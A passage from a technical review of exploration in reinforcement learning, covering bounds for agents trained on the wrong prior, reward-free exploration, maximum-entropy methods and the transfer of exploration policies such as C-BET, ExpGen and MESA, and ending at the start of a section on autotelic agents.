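TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to any one set of bandits. It is 0 for identical priors and 1 for priors that have no bandits in common. The proof assumes that the average payouts of the best and worst arms never differ by more than B under the true prior. It works for any number of arms and priors of any shape.

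With ten pulls, B = 1 and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 2. The formula stops being useful once the distance exceeds 1/(2H), which is 0.05 for ten pulls, because the limit it gives is then greater than H × B, the most any agent can lose. In the two-arm example, the training prior puts all its probability on two pairs of payouts, and the test prior gives those pairs a total probability of 2/9. The distance is therefore 7/9, and the formula allows a loss of about 156 in a task where an agent can earn at most 10.

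Simchowitz and colleagues show that in the worst case the limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor. They also extend the limit to other algorithms whose choices change only slightly when their beliefs change slightly. Bayes-optimal agents don't generally have this property, because when two arms are almost equally good, a tiny change in belief can make them switch from one to the other.

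A simpler argument covers Bayes-optimal agents when payouts lie between 0 and 1. Any fixed policy then earns between 0 and H in every bandit, so changing the prior can change its average reward by at most H × TV. An agent that plans with the wrong prior may underestimate the best policy's average reward by that much and overestimate its chosen policy's by the same amount, so it loses at most 2H × TV. This limit is better, but once TV reaches ½ it is no lower than H, the largest loss possible. If training gave the test rewards no probability, TV is 1 and neither limit is informative.

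A wrong prior can matter less in long tasks than these formulas suggest. Simchowitz and colleagues explain that, with enough pulls, a Bayesian algorithm should recover as long as its prior gave the true environment even a tiny probability. This doesn't help much when time is short, and they give the example of a news site that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves.

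### When training leaves little exploration to transfer

So far the agents have learned to explore in training, and the difficulty has come afterwards. But training can also produce an agent that doesn't explore at all, sometimes because not exploring is the best policy. Lange and Sprekeler, in *Learning Not to Learn*, study a bandit in which one arm always pays 0. The other has an average payout μ, drawn for each episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p, and its individual payouts vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l. If the agent tries the uncertain arm n times in an episode of T pulls and then commits to one arm, it can expect to earn

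−n + (T − n) × E[μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the trial pulls. The first term is the average cost of those pulls, and the second is what the agent gains by keeping the uncertain arm whenever it looks better than 0.

Suppose σ_l is zero, so that one pull reveals μ exactly. With σ_p = 1, knowing μ adds about 0.083 to the expected reward of each remaining pull. Trying the arm once therefore raises the expected total reward by about 7.2 when T is 100 but lowers it by about 0.25 when T is 10. With σ_p = 0.5, the uncertain arm is so rarely the better one that even 99 later pulls don't make up for the expected loss on the first. Noisier rewards make exploration less worthwhile, because the agent needs more pulls to find out whether the arm is any good.

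Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² agents across a grid of values for σ_p and σ_l and found the same sharp divide. Agents on one side explored and adapted, while those on the other always took the safe arm, even in episodes where the uncertain arm was better. Near the divide, the outcome also depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting conditions, on a task where exploring was slightly better. Some learned to explore and others never tried the uncertain arm, so an average over all the networks would describe neither group well.

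Lange and Sprekeler measured exploration by counting pulls of the uncertain arm in tests where its average payout was always −1. The agents had no indication that exploring was useless in these tests, so their pulls aren't evidence of a general drive to explore.

The length of training episodes matters in mazes too. In a grid with a small reward in a fixed place and larger ones in uncertain places, agents trained on short episodes kept walking to the small reward, while agents trained on longer episodes searched for the larger ones. When test episodes differed in length from training episodes, agents earned less per step, and the loss grew with the difference. So exploration can fail to transfer even when the reward function stays the same.

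Agents can also fail to explore when exploring is clearly the best policy. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2024) traces this to a trap early in training. A new agent can't yet make good use of what it discovers, so exploring lowers its reward and brings little benefit. Training then makes the agent explore less, and without exploring, it never gets the practice it needs to exploit its discoveries. This happens only when exploring means giving up immediate reward and helps only if the agent reliably uses the results.

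One of their bandits has an arm that always pays 0.5, while the other arms pay 0 on average, though some pay much more. Over 100 pulls, the best policy is to search for a better arm and stay with it. Four of five RL² training runs produced an agent that pulled only the safe arm and earned exactly 50. The five runs averaged 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. When the safe arm paid 0, the same as the other arms' average, RL² learned to explore and did well.

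Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy is trained to earn as much as it can in one episode, using what earlier episodes revealed. The explore policy gets credit only for helping the exploit policy earn more. After training, the designers choose how many episodes the agent should explore before it switches to exploiting. First-Explore earned 127.7 in the bandit with the safe arm.

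It also helped in a maze where each prize had a 30% chance of being worth +1 and was otherwise worth −1. RL² and a later method, VariBAD, learned to spin on the spot and earned nothing, while First-Explore earned 0.47, where the best possible score is at most 0.64. HyperX, which gives the agent an intrinsic reward for novelty and gradually removes it during training, earned only 0.07, and four of its five runs produced agents that barely moved. An agent rewarded for exploring early in training may therefore stop exploring once the bonus is removed.

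First-Explore makes it easier to learn exploration, but its explore policy still learns to explore in ways that help an exploit policy trained on the same tasks. Norman and Clune tested both policies on new environments from the training distribution, so their results show better exploration under that prior but don't show that it transfers to unrelated rewards.

### Whether a broad enough prior solves the problem

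One reply is that the training priors were too narrow, and that few test rewards would be unfamiliar to an agent trained on a wide enough range of tasks. This could work well in the two-arm example if 99% of training episodes used the original arms and 1% used arms from the test. A first payout of 0.5 would then occur only in the rare episodes, so a Bayes-optimal agent that saw it would try the other arm and earn 6.33, while losing nothing in the original tasks.

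An agent can also learn to recognise which conditions it is in. In another experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, the arms' payout probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the agent was not told which. The trained agent inferred the rate of change from its rewards and relied more on recent payouts when the probabilities changed quickly. It had lower regret than Thompson sampling and the other fixed rules in the comparison.

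But including a task in training doesn't ensure that the agent learns to handle it. In the mixed two-arm example, a first payout of 0.5 occurs in only one episode in 300. Learning to try the other arm would add only about 0.004 to an average reward of about 9.5 per episode. A real network might never learn from such a small difference, and adding more tasks doesn't remove the trap that Norman and Clune describe.

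Training on a broader range of tasks can also make exploration less efficient. The independent bandits include every possible pair of payout chances, including all the linked ones. Yet agents trained on them did worse on linked arms than agents trained on any linked family, because they hadn't learned that one arm gives information about the other. An agent that must consider more possibilities generally needs more evidence to tell them apart. Lange and Sprekeler's analysis suggests that if gathering that evidence takes too long, the best policy may be not to explore at all.

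A broad prior still leaves some tasks out, and a Bayes-optimal agent has no special response to them. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as ambiguity-neutral, meaning that they act in new situations as if they knew exactly how uncertain they were. The paper proposes changes to meta-training so that agents behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge, and its tests on simple decision problems suggest that this can work. An agent trained this way might notice that a payout of 0.5 is strange instead of treating it as an ordinary win, but it might then play safe instead of exploring.

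Norman and Clune believe that First-Explore could develop a general drive like curiosity, given enough computing power and a series of increasingly difficult tasks. This is possible, but they haven't tested it, and a broad prior alone gives little reason to expect it. A Bayes-optimal agent stops giving up reward for information once that information can't improve its later choices, however many tasks it trained on. If an agent kept exploring after that point, in a situation its training had covered, the habit would have come from suboptimal training.

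## Exploration that serves every reward function

Suppose a prize is in one of twenty closed boxes, and an agent opens boxes one at a time until it finds it. If the prize is equally likely to be in any box, an agent that never reopens a box needs (1 + 2 + … + 20)/20 = 10.5 looks on average, whatever order it searches in. An agent that picks a box at random each time, including boxes it has already opened, needs 20. Remembering which boxes it has opened therefore nearly halves the agent's search time, even if it knows nothing about where the prize tends to be.

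Now suppose the agent trained only on prizes in boxes 1 to 5 and learned to search in numerical order. It takes 3 looks on average when the prize is in those boxes, but 18 when the prize is in boxes 16 to 20. Even then it beats random picking by 2 looks because it never opens a box twice, a habit that helps wherever the prize is. Searching in numerical order helps only if the prize tends to be in the low-numbered boxes.

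The numerical search still takes an average of 10.5 looks across all twenty boxes, since any order that finds some boxes sooner finds others later. An agent that shuffles the boxes first needs 10.5 looks on average wherever the prize is. No method can guarantee a lower average for every location, because every search averages at least 10.5 across the twenty boxes. A single exploration strategy that aims at coverage can therefore serve every reward function in this family, but a faster one has to rely on a prior about where the prize is.

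### Exploring before the reward is known

Boxes are an easy case because the agent can open any of them at any time. In most environments, the agent must reach a state before it can learn what happens there, and the same action may have different results. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out what an agent can guarantee under these conditions if it learns its reward function only after it has finished exploring.

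Their protocol has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes of H steps each and records its states and actions but gets no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, possibly one that an adversary chose, and can no longer act in the environment. It must use its records to compute an ε-optimal policy, whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total is at most H. Zero-shot RL uses a similar separation.

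This arrangement suits cases where collecting data is expensive and the goals may change. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of researchers reanalysing clinical trial data for an outcome that nobody specified at the start. Data gathered for one reward may not be enough for another, because the agent has little reason to keep visiting states that don't lead to the first reward.

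The algorithm that Jin and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. For each state s and step h, it sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward, which produces policies that reach s at step h as often as possible.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random and follows it. At the target state the agent acts at random, so that it tries every action there.
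3. It estimates the dynamics by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
4. Once it has the reward function, it uses a standard planning method to find a good policy for the estimated dynamics.

Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. They set δ = ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. The algorithm can ignore insignificant states. There are at most S × H combinations of state and step, so the chance of meeting an insignificant one during an episode is at most SHδ = ε/(2H). The total reward in an episode is at most H, so these states can change its expected value by at most ε/2.

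The algorithm tries each action in each significant state at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could, where A is the number of actions.

### What it costs to prepare for every reward

The algorithm needs about S²AH⁵/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term matters less as ε shrinks. Jin and colleagues prove that every algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes in the worst case. With one reward known in advance, about SAH²/ε² episodes are enough, so preparing for every reward takes about S times as many.

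The proof of the lower bound shows where this factor comes from. It uses a corridor in which each action leads to one of many rooms with nearly equal probability. If the agent knows which rooms give reward, it needs to learn only the average reward that follows each action. If any combination of rooms might give reward, it needs an accurate estimate of the whole distribution over rooms, which takes a number of tries proportional to the number of rooms. Jin and colleagues put many such corridors at the ends of a branching maze and choose rewards that make each corridor matter in turn. The agent then has to explore roughly S corridors with roughly S rooms each, so the number of tries grows as S².

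The agent needs much less exploration when it has to prepare for only a limited number of rewards. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) considers N tasks whose rewards the agent doesn't see while exploring. Afterwards, the agent gets a sample of each task's reward for every action it recorded, instead of the full reward functions. The paper's algorithm, UCBZero, sets all rewards to zero during exploration and gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the agent repeats it. The agent picks actions by the total bonus it expects over the rest of the episode, so it will cross familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one.

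UCBZero needs about log(N) × SAH⁵/ε² episodes, and Zhang and colleagues prove that any algorithm for this problem needs at least log(N) × SAH²/ε². Going from a thousand tasks to a million only doubles the logarithm. More tasks make it more likely that at least one estimate is badly wrong, but the chance of such an error in any one task falls exponentially as data accumulate.

This helps explain the extra factor of S, because Jin and colleagues' proof uses a number of rewards that grows exponentially with S. If N is about e^S, then log(N) is about S, and S × SA gives S²A again. Most applications have far fewer goals. For example, a robot that must learn to reach every state at every step has only S × H goals.

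Zhang and colleagues also found that, unless N is extremely large, UCBZero's bound has the same leading terms as the bound for the algorithm it is based on, which receives rewards from a single reward function throughout learning. Collecting reward while exploring doesn't necessarily help an agent learn a good policy faster, but it matters when the reward earned during learning counts, as in a bandit problem.

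### Tighter results up to 2026

Later work has mostly reduced the powers of H. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) lowered the leading term from H⁵ to H⁴ with an algorithm that directly reduces its estimation error for every policy under every reward. Ménard and colleagues lowered it to H³ in 2021. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states lower powers because it caps the total reward of an episode at 1. On the scale used here, its result is S²AH²/ε² for environments whose dynamics are the same at every step, which matches Jin and colleagues' lower bound.

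*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) settled the case where the dynamics may differ from step to step by proving that H³ is necessary. The 2021 algorithm is therefore optimal apart from constants and logarithms. In the paper's construction, the agent can wait at the start, and the results depend on when it leaves, so it must learn about each departure time separately. The table gives the number of episodes in this setting.

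| Rewards to prepare for | Enough for some algorithm | Minimum for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | SAH³/ε² if ε is small enough | SAH³/ε² |
| One from a limited class | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | SAH³/ε² |
| Any reward | S²AH³/ε² | S²AH³/ε² |

A limited class is one whose size grows at most polynomially in S, A and H. For an environment with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with ε set to 0.1, the minimum is 8 million for one reward and 160 million for any reward. These aren't real episode counts, because the formulas omit constants, but going by their ratio, learning 20 rewards separately from scratch would take about as many episodes as preparing for any reward.

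The saving for a limited class is harder to obtain. In this example, the second term in the table is also 160 million, and it falls below the first only when ε is under 1/(SH), or 0.005. That is still a large improvement over the best earlier algorithm, whose second term dominates until ε falls to about two billionths.

### Visiting states as evenly as possible

Instead of starting from the rewards an agent might face, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, set a goal for the exploration itself. The agent should spread its visits over the states as evenly as it can, which means maximising the entropy

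−Σ_s d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. Dividing its time equally among 20 states gives an entropy of log 20, or about 3.00. An agent that stays within five of them can reach only log 5, or about 1.61.

The algorithm builds a mixture of policies. In each round it estimates how often the current mixture visits each state, sets a reward that is highest for the least-visited states, trains a policy on that reward and adds the policy to the mixture with a small weight. Hazan and colleagues tried this on a simulated car, a pendulum and a walking robot called Ant. Over 20 runs, Ant reached more distinct positions on average as the mixture grew. But they describe the experiments as preliminary, and they compared Ant's exploration only with that of a random policy.

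High entropy also doesn't guarantee that an agent visits every state. An agent that divides its time equally among 19 of 20 states has an entropy of log 19, about 2.94. This is 98% of the maximum, yet the agent would never find a reward in the twentieth state. Its entropy is only about 0.05, or 1/20, below the maximum. Jin and colleagues calculate that, with S states, the error in the entropy must be of order 1/S for the method to give coverage like theirs, and the number of episodes then grows with S⁵.

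Ridel and Cohen instead maximize the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities. This sum falls without limit as any one probability approaches zero, which strongly penalizes neglecting even a single state. Their algorithm approximates this objective by giving each action a reward of 1/(c + n), where n is the number of times the agent has already taken that action in the same state at the same step. The constant c keeps the algorithm from spending too long on states it can hardly reach.

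### Why this is not yet a general drive

All these algorithms explore because their designers gave them an intrinsic reward for doing so. They show that one way of exploring can prepare an agent for any reward, but not that training on ordinary rewards would produce it. Training might produce something similar if the prize were equally likely to be in any of the twenty boxes, since searching without repeats is then Bayes-optimal. But the agent's prior about where the prize is could explain that behaviour without a general drive to explore. A researcher could test for such a drive by making the boxes transparent and subtracting a little reward for each one the agent opened, so that opening an empty box would only lose reward.

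Reward-free exploration also avoids the conflict between exploring and collecting reward, because the agent isn't scored during the exploration phase. Suppose the reward turns out to be 0 for entering cell 7 and 1 otherwise. The algorithm will have entered cell 7 many times while exploring, and it can use those visits to plan a route that avoids it. If those visits had counted toward its score, exploring thoroughly would have been a poor policy. The guarantee is that the agent can plan a good policy for any reward function after exploring, not that it does well under every reward function while it explores.

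The agent carries its estimate of the dynamics from one reward to the next. If someone moves a wall, that estimate is wrong near the wall and the guarantee no longer holds. The same algorithm will work in a new building, but it starts with no data and has to do the full amount of exploration again, however many buildings it has explored before. Meta-RL is meant to remove the need for this by making the agent better at exploring unfamiliar environments. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) mentions theoretical work that lets the dynamics depend on a context, though the possible dynamics come from a finite class.

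These proofs also restrict "any reward" to rewards that depend only on the current state, action and step. A reward for touching the blue floor and then the grey one qualifies only if the state records whether the agent has touched the blue floor, which doubles the number of states.

### Worlds too large to cover

The number of states quickly becomes the main obstacle. If each of the twenty boxes can be open or closed, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) states, and S² is about a trillion. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that bounds of this kind can be "unacceptably large in practice".

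Their remedy is to describe each state and action by d numbers called features, and to assume that the transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of these features. An agent can then learn about a state it has never visited from others with similar features. Their algorithm needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes, however many states there are. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to d²H⁵/ε² and proved that even an agent given its reward in advance needs at least d²H²/ε² in the worst case. Apart from powers of H, preparing for every reward therefore takes no more episodes in the worst case than preparing for one.

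This result covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. If the features record an object's position but not its colour, a reward for finding red objects may fall outside the guarantee. Wang and colleagues also show how much the assumption about the dynamics matters. If the features can express only how much reward the best policy will earn after each action, any reward-free algorithm may need exponentially many episodes, even when actions have no random effects. A polynomial number is enough when the reward is known and there is no randomness.

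Without such features, an agent in a large world must leave most states unvisited and needs some basis for choosing which. In the room with a million combinations, it could assume that the boxes don't affect one another and open each once. That takes twenty actions, but the agent would miss a door that unlocks only when boxes 3, 8 and 17 are open and all the others are closed.

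## Separate exploration policies moved to new environments

When an environment is too large to explore fully, experience in other environments could help an agent choose what to try first. Several research groups have trained a policy only to explore, then given it to an agent with a new task. This makes transfer easier to study because once the exploration policy is frozen, it can't adapt to the new reward, so any help it gives must come from its earlier training.

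### An advisor for exploratory steps

Garcia and Thomas (2019), in *A Meta-MDP Approach to Exploration for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, split the agent's behaviour into two policies. The exploitation policy starts afresh on each task and learns from that task's reward. The exploration policy, which they call the advisor, carries over from task to task. At each step of episode i, the agent follows the advisor with probability ε_i and the exploitation policy otherwise. Many standard algorithms instead explore by picking random actions.

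This is a form of meta-RL in which the outer loop trains only the advisor. One episode for the advisor is an agent's whole attempt to learn one task, and training raises the total reward the agent collects while learning. Garcia and Thomas prove that finding the best advisor is a Markov decision process whose state includes the current task, the episode number and the agent's memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore train the advisor, although it may need many tasks.

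The tasks share states and actions but may differ in rewards and dynamics, so a test task can have new rewards and new dynamics. One of the paper's examples is keeping vehicles with different handling in a lane. But new tasks still come from the training distribution. Over that distribution, the best possible advisor does at least as well on average as random choice, because choosing at random is one of the policies it could use. Garcia and Thomas report that a learned advisor helped in their experiments. Outside the distribution, a learned advisor could do worse than random choice, as a bandit agent with the wrong prior can. The proof also doesn't show that an advisor beats a fresh novelty bonus, which changes what the agent learns from as well as how it acts.

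Garcia and Thomas deliberately set aside the questions of when and how much to explore. Their method can transfer skill at exploring, but the designer determines the agent's tendency to explore by choosing every ε_i in advance.

### A reward for rare changes

In *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021) trained an exploration policy without task rewards. Their method, Change-Based Exploration Transfer (C-BET), is meant to address a weakness of ordinary novelty bonuses. An agent that has seen many keys earns little novelty reward for picking up another, even in a building where that key opens the only door. C-BET was designed to teach the agent that some objects are worth trying in any environment.

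C-BET's intrinsic reward for a move that ends in state s′ is

r = 1 / (N(c) + N(s′))

where N(s′) counts how often the agent has seen that state and N(c) counts how often it has seen the change c that the move caused. To measure the change, C-BET subtracts the panoramic view before the move from the view after it, so turning on the spot changes nothing. Suppose the agent has seen the new state 4 times. If it got there through a change it has seen 996 times, such as a step along an empty corridor, it earns 1/1000. If it picked up a key, a change it has seen 6 times, it earns 1/10. The reward is high only when the state and the change are both rare.

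As the counts grow, the reward shrinks to zero, and every policy becomes equally good. Clearing the counts at the start of each episode creates a different problem. In the paper's example, an agent starts at A and can go to B or D. From B it can go to C and back, while D is a dead end. Because the counts restart every episode, B and C together always give more reward than D, so the agent never visits D. C-BET clears the counts at random, once every 1,000 steps on average, so the agent often begins an episode with counts from earlier ones.

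After this pre-training, the exploration policy gives each action a score f_i, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On a new task, C-BET freezes these scores and adds the scores f_e of a second policy, which learns from the task's reward:

π = softmax(f_e + f_i)

Suppose the agent is next to a key, and f_i is 2 points higher for picking it up than for walking past it. While f_e is the same for both actions, the agent is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to pick up the key. As the agent finds rewards, f_e grows and gradually outweighs f_i.

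### How C-BET did in new environments

Parisi and colleagues ran their main tests in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors, balls and boxes. They pre-trained an exploration policy on three environments and moved it to ten, seven of which they count as new. The tasks included unlocking a door, picking up a ball and reaching a green square. The policy had not trained on any of these rewards. Some mazes also had a new mechanism in which the agent had to open boxes to get the keys. The actions and object types stayed the same.

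Before any learning from task rewards, the policy pre-trained on three environments completed all ten tasks at least some of the time. C-BET's success rate was 33.6%, averaged over a set of policies that also includes those pre-trained on a single environment. Rewarding only rare states, with the same random resets, gave 28.3%, and rewarding only rare changes gave 18.2%, so most of the success did not depend on combining the two counts. Policies from three other methods, which rewarded errors in the agent's predictions, did little better than a random policy.

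Parisi and colleagues also trained agents from scratch with each intrinsic reward added to the task reward. For the prediction-error methods, this usually worked better than transferring a policy. Agents given a bonus for rare states solved a six-room environment when trained from scratch but failed there after transfer. C-BET pre-trained on three environments did best overall and solved the hardest maze, which no other method solved with or without pre-training. The pre-trained agents had 50 million extra steps of practice, however. No method learned the largest multi-room environment. C-BET's exploration policy sometimes reached the goal there on its own, but adding the untrained scores f_e disrupted it.

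A second set of tests used Habitat, a simulator with realistic scans of indoor spaces. The policies trained in one apartment and then explored seven other scenes with no task reward. C-BET visited more than twice as many distinct positions as any other trained policy, and in many scenes the others did worse than a random policy. All the trained policies had practised the same movements in the same apartment, so the ability to move about doesn't explain C-BET's lead. These tests show that exploration skill can transfer to a new environment, but they can't show whether it helps with a new reward.

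### When exploring works against the task

Parisi and colleagues warn that when exploration and the task's goal are misaligned, a highly exploratory policy may delay the discovery of rewards or lead the agent to dangerous objects that looked interesting in pre-training. MiniGrid hardly tests this, because the keys and doors that C-BET favours usually lie on the way to the goal. For misaligned tasks, Parisi and colleagues suggest multiplying f_i by a factor that shrinks over time.

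The frozen scores act much like the weight b in the rule that an agent explores when V + b is greater than c. They push the agent towards rare changes whatever the new reward is, until f_e outweighs them. In this sense C-BET gives an agent something close to a general drive, though its designers built that drive in, as in reward-free exploration.

One C-BET experiment did include novelty with no practical use. A ball in a multi-room environment changed colour at random whenever the agent chose the action "drop". After pre-training there, the C-BET policy chose "drop" 12.8% of the time, compared with 6.0% without the colour changes, and its success rate on the ten test environments fell from 11.4% to 9.8%. A policy rewarded for rare states chose "drop" more often, 22.2% of the time, yet its success rate rose from 9.7% to 17.9%. Without the ball, it had used 29% of its actions mostly to open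 and close doors. How much a useless exploratory habit hurts performance therefore depends partly on what the agent would otherwise have done.

### Whether exploration is harder to memorise

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) argue that a network can memorise reward-seeking behaviour more easily than exploration. In one example, they trained an agent on 128 mazes where it could see its own position but not the walls or the goal. It solved 85% of these mazes but did no better than an untrained policy on new ones. It had learned to identify the maze from the results of its moves and then follow a memorised route.

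Zisselman and colleagues' explanation is that the reward in each level points to one specific route, which a network can store, while exploration is more varied. They add that a policy trained only to spread its visits evenly contains no information about the training rewards, so it can't overfit to them. New mazes also have new walls, which this argument doesn't address. Zisselman and colleagues say it is an open question whether such a policy is also less sensitive to changes in the dynamics.

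They tested the idea on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with program-generated levels. The exploration policy earned an intrinsic reward for reaching screens unlike those it had seen in the episode. After training on 200 levels, its intrinsic score was 1.7% lower on new levels in Maze, 8.5% lower in Jumper and 4.3% lower in Miner. Agents trained on the games' own rewards scored 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1% lower. In an appendix, the gap for Maze is 7.7% under the setting used for all games and up to 19.7% under others, so the advantage may be smaller than the main figures suggest.

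A small gap between scores on old and new levels doesn't by itself show good exploration, since a random policy would also have one. Better evidence is that the exploration policy earned over 90% of the score of a hand-written rule that follows the maze's walls. It also explored every reachable part of 70% of the mazes.

To use this policy on a task, Zisselman and colleagues combined it with ten networks trained on the game's reward. When enough of the networks choose the same action (six of the ten in Maze), the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent explores for a few steps to try to reach a place where enough of them agree again. The table compares this method, ExpGen, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with the best of five other methods. All scores are for new levels.

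| Game | PPO | ExpGen | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 5.5 | 23.3 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

Random exploration did not do as well. The agent scored 6.2 in Maze when it took random actions during disagreements. Adding a novelty bonus to a single agent's training also helped less than ExpGen did. The agent could not use a novelty bonus to learn on the new levels because it had to play them without further training.

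ExpGen fails where exploration isn't the main difficulty. In Plunder, for example, a method that trains the network to ignore irrelevant visual details did much better, and ExpGen improved greatly when combined with that method. Every method in the comparison scored poorly on Dodgeball. Ninja was the only game where exploration generalised less well than reward-seeking.

These tests used new levels but kept each game's reward rule, which the ten reward-seeking networks had trained on. The exploration policy had not trained on that rule, but it still learned to avoid the goal in mazes. Reaching the goal ends the episode and cuts off further intrinsic reward, so the policy learned to visit everything else. Zisselman and colleagues therefore needed the reward-seeking networks to complete the task.

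### Exploration aimed at earlier rewards

C-BET and ExpGen keep task rewards out of the exploration policy's training. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) include them in *MESA*, arguing that agents working in a team face too many combinations of actions to try them all. In their basic example, two players each choose one of ten actions. They get a reward of 1 if both choose a hidden target action, 0.5 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Of the 100 combinations, one gives 1, 81 give 0.5 and 18 give 0. A player who chooses the target action alone therefore gets 0 instead of 0.5. If the players always choose the same action, they can find the target by testing only ten combinations, whichever action it is.

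MESA records the combinations of states and actions that led to high rewards in earlier tasks, then trains several exploration policies to reach as many of them as possible. On a new task, the agents learn a policy of their own, but the exploration policies control some episodes, mostly early in training.

In MESA's hardest test, three agents had to coordinate on distant landmarks without knowing which was the target. The exploration policies had trained only on tasks with two agents, or with three agents and nearer landmarks, but they still reached high-reward states more often than a random policy. Agents that learned with their help consistently found the best outcome, while the same learning algorithm alone reached only the second-best. Part of this gain may have come from the agents imitating the exploration policies at the start of learning. In easier tests, agents with fresh novelty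 bonuses also mostly reached only the second-best outcome, and MESA outperformed a version of C-BET adapted for teams.

The landmark positions and the number of agents could both be new, but the reward rule came from the same family. The paper's own analysis shows why this matters. The probability that MESA's exploration misses a goal x is about

(1 − εq(x))^N

where N is the number of goals in the training data, q(x) is how densely they lie around x, and ε is the size of the neighbourhood that the policies learn to search around each one. If εq(x) is 0.01, then 300 training goals leave about a 5% chance of missing x. If training never rewarded anything near x, q(x) is zero and the policies miss it however many goals they trained on. MESA therefore fits the fitted-habits hypothesis by design, and its success on harder tasks doesn't suggest that it would help with an unrelated reward.

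### Exploration that stays on after a change

An agent can also keep exploring throughout its life instead of carrying a frozen policy to each new task. Balloch and colleagues recommended this for agents whose task may change without warning. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) compares ten exploration methods with plain PPO under such changes. Each agent trained until it had mastered a task, then kept learning after the environment's dynamics changed and the objective stayed the same. In one test a different key opened the door, in another harmless lava became deadly, and in a third a walking robot's thighs doubled in length.

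The table gives the millions of steps that agents needed to reach 95% of their best performance after the change.

| Method | New key | Deadly lava | Longer thighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with no added exploration | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets, which adds noise to the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| RE3, which rewards varied states | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| ICM, which rewards prediction errors | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

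The paper concludes that noise and rewards for diversity helped most consistently. However, RE3 was the fastest method with deadly lava but slower than plain PPO with longer thighs. The averages leave out runs that never recovered, which makes the weaker methods look better than they are. With deadly lava, only 30% of ICM runs recovered, compared with 60% for plain PPO and 80% for NoisyNets, so a novelty bonus that is still active can be worse than none.

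A short recovery time can also hide a failure to explore. In another test, deadly lava became harmless and opened a shortcut to the goal. ICM tied for the fastest recovery but often failed to find the shortcut. It probably recovered quickly because the old route still worked and its agents lost almost nothing by staying on it.

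## Agents that set their own goals, tested on outside rewards

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for seeing or doing something unusual, but doesn't give it a goal. An autotelic agent sets its own goals, such as getting a key to a door, and practises reaching them. It trains without any outside reward, so its performance on outside rewards afterwards is a good test of transfer, unless those rewards happen to match goals it set itself.

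### How an agent sets and scores its own goals

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, take the word "autotelic" from the Greek for "self" and "end". They define a goal as a pair: a compact description of what the agent is to achieve, and a function that measures progress towards it. An autotelic agent therefore carries its own reward functions. It learns in a loop:

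1. The agent observes the starting state and picks a goal.
2. It acts, using a policy that takes the goal as an input, and stores what happened.
3. It scores the attempt with its own progress function. It can also score the same attempt against other goals, so a failed attempt to put a ball on a table may count as a successful attempt to put it on the floor.
4. It updates its policy and its rule for choosing goals, then starts again.

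Researchers in developmental robotics, who model robot learning on how children learn, used loops like this to teach robots to walk and use tools before anyone combined these loops with deep reinforcement learning. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals. For simpler autotelic agents, designers still decide which goals are possible and how to score them.

Colas and colleagues suggest evaluating such agents by their coverage, their success on goals held out of training, and how fast they learn tasks that someone else defines. They caution that the last measure is only a proxy, because an agent that builds up skills isn't aiming at any particular future task. It is still the most informative of the three about transfer, because a held-out goal that the agent could have set itself belongs to the agent's own reward family.

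### Skills learned without an outside reward

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced an early and influential method, DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a number z at random, and the agent's behaviour depends on z until the episode ends. The behaviour that goes with each number is a skill. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is

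r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

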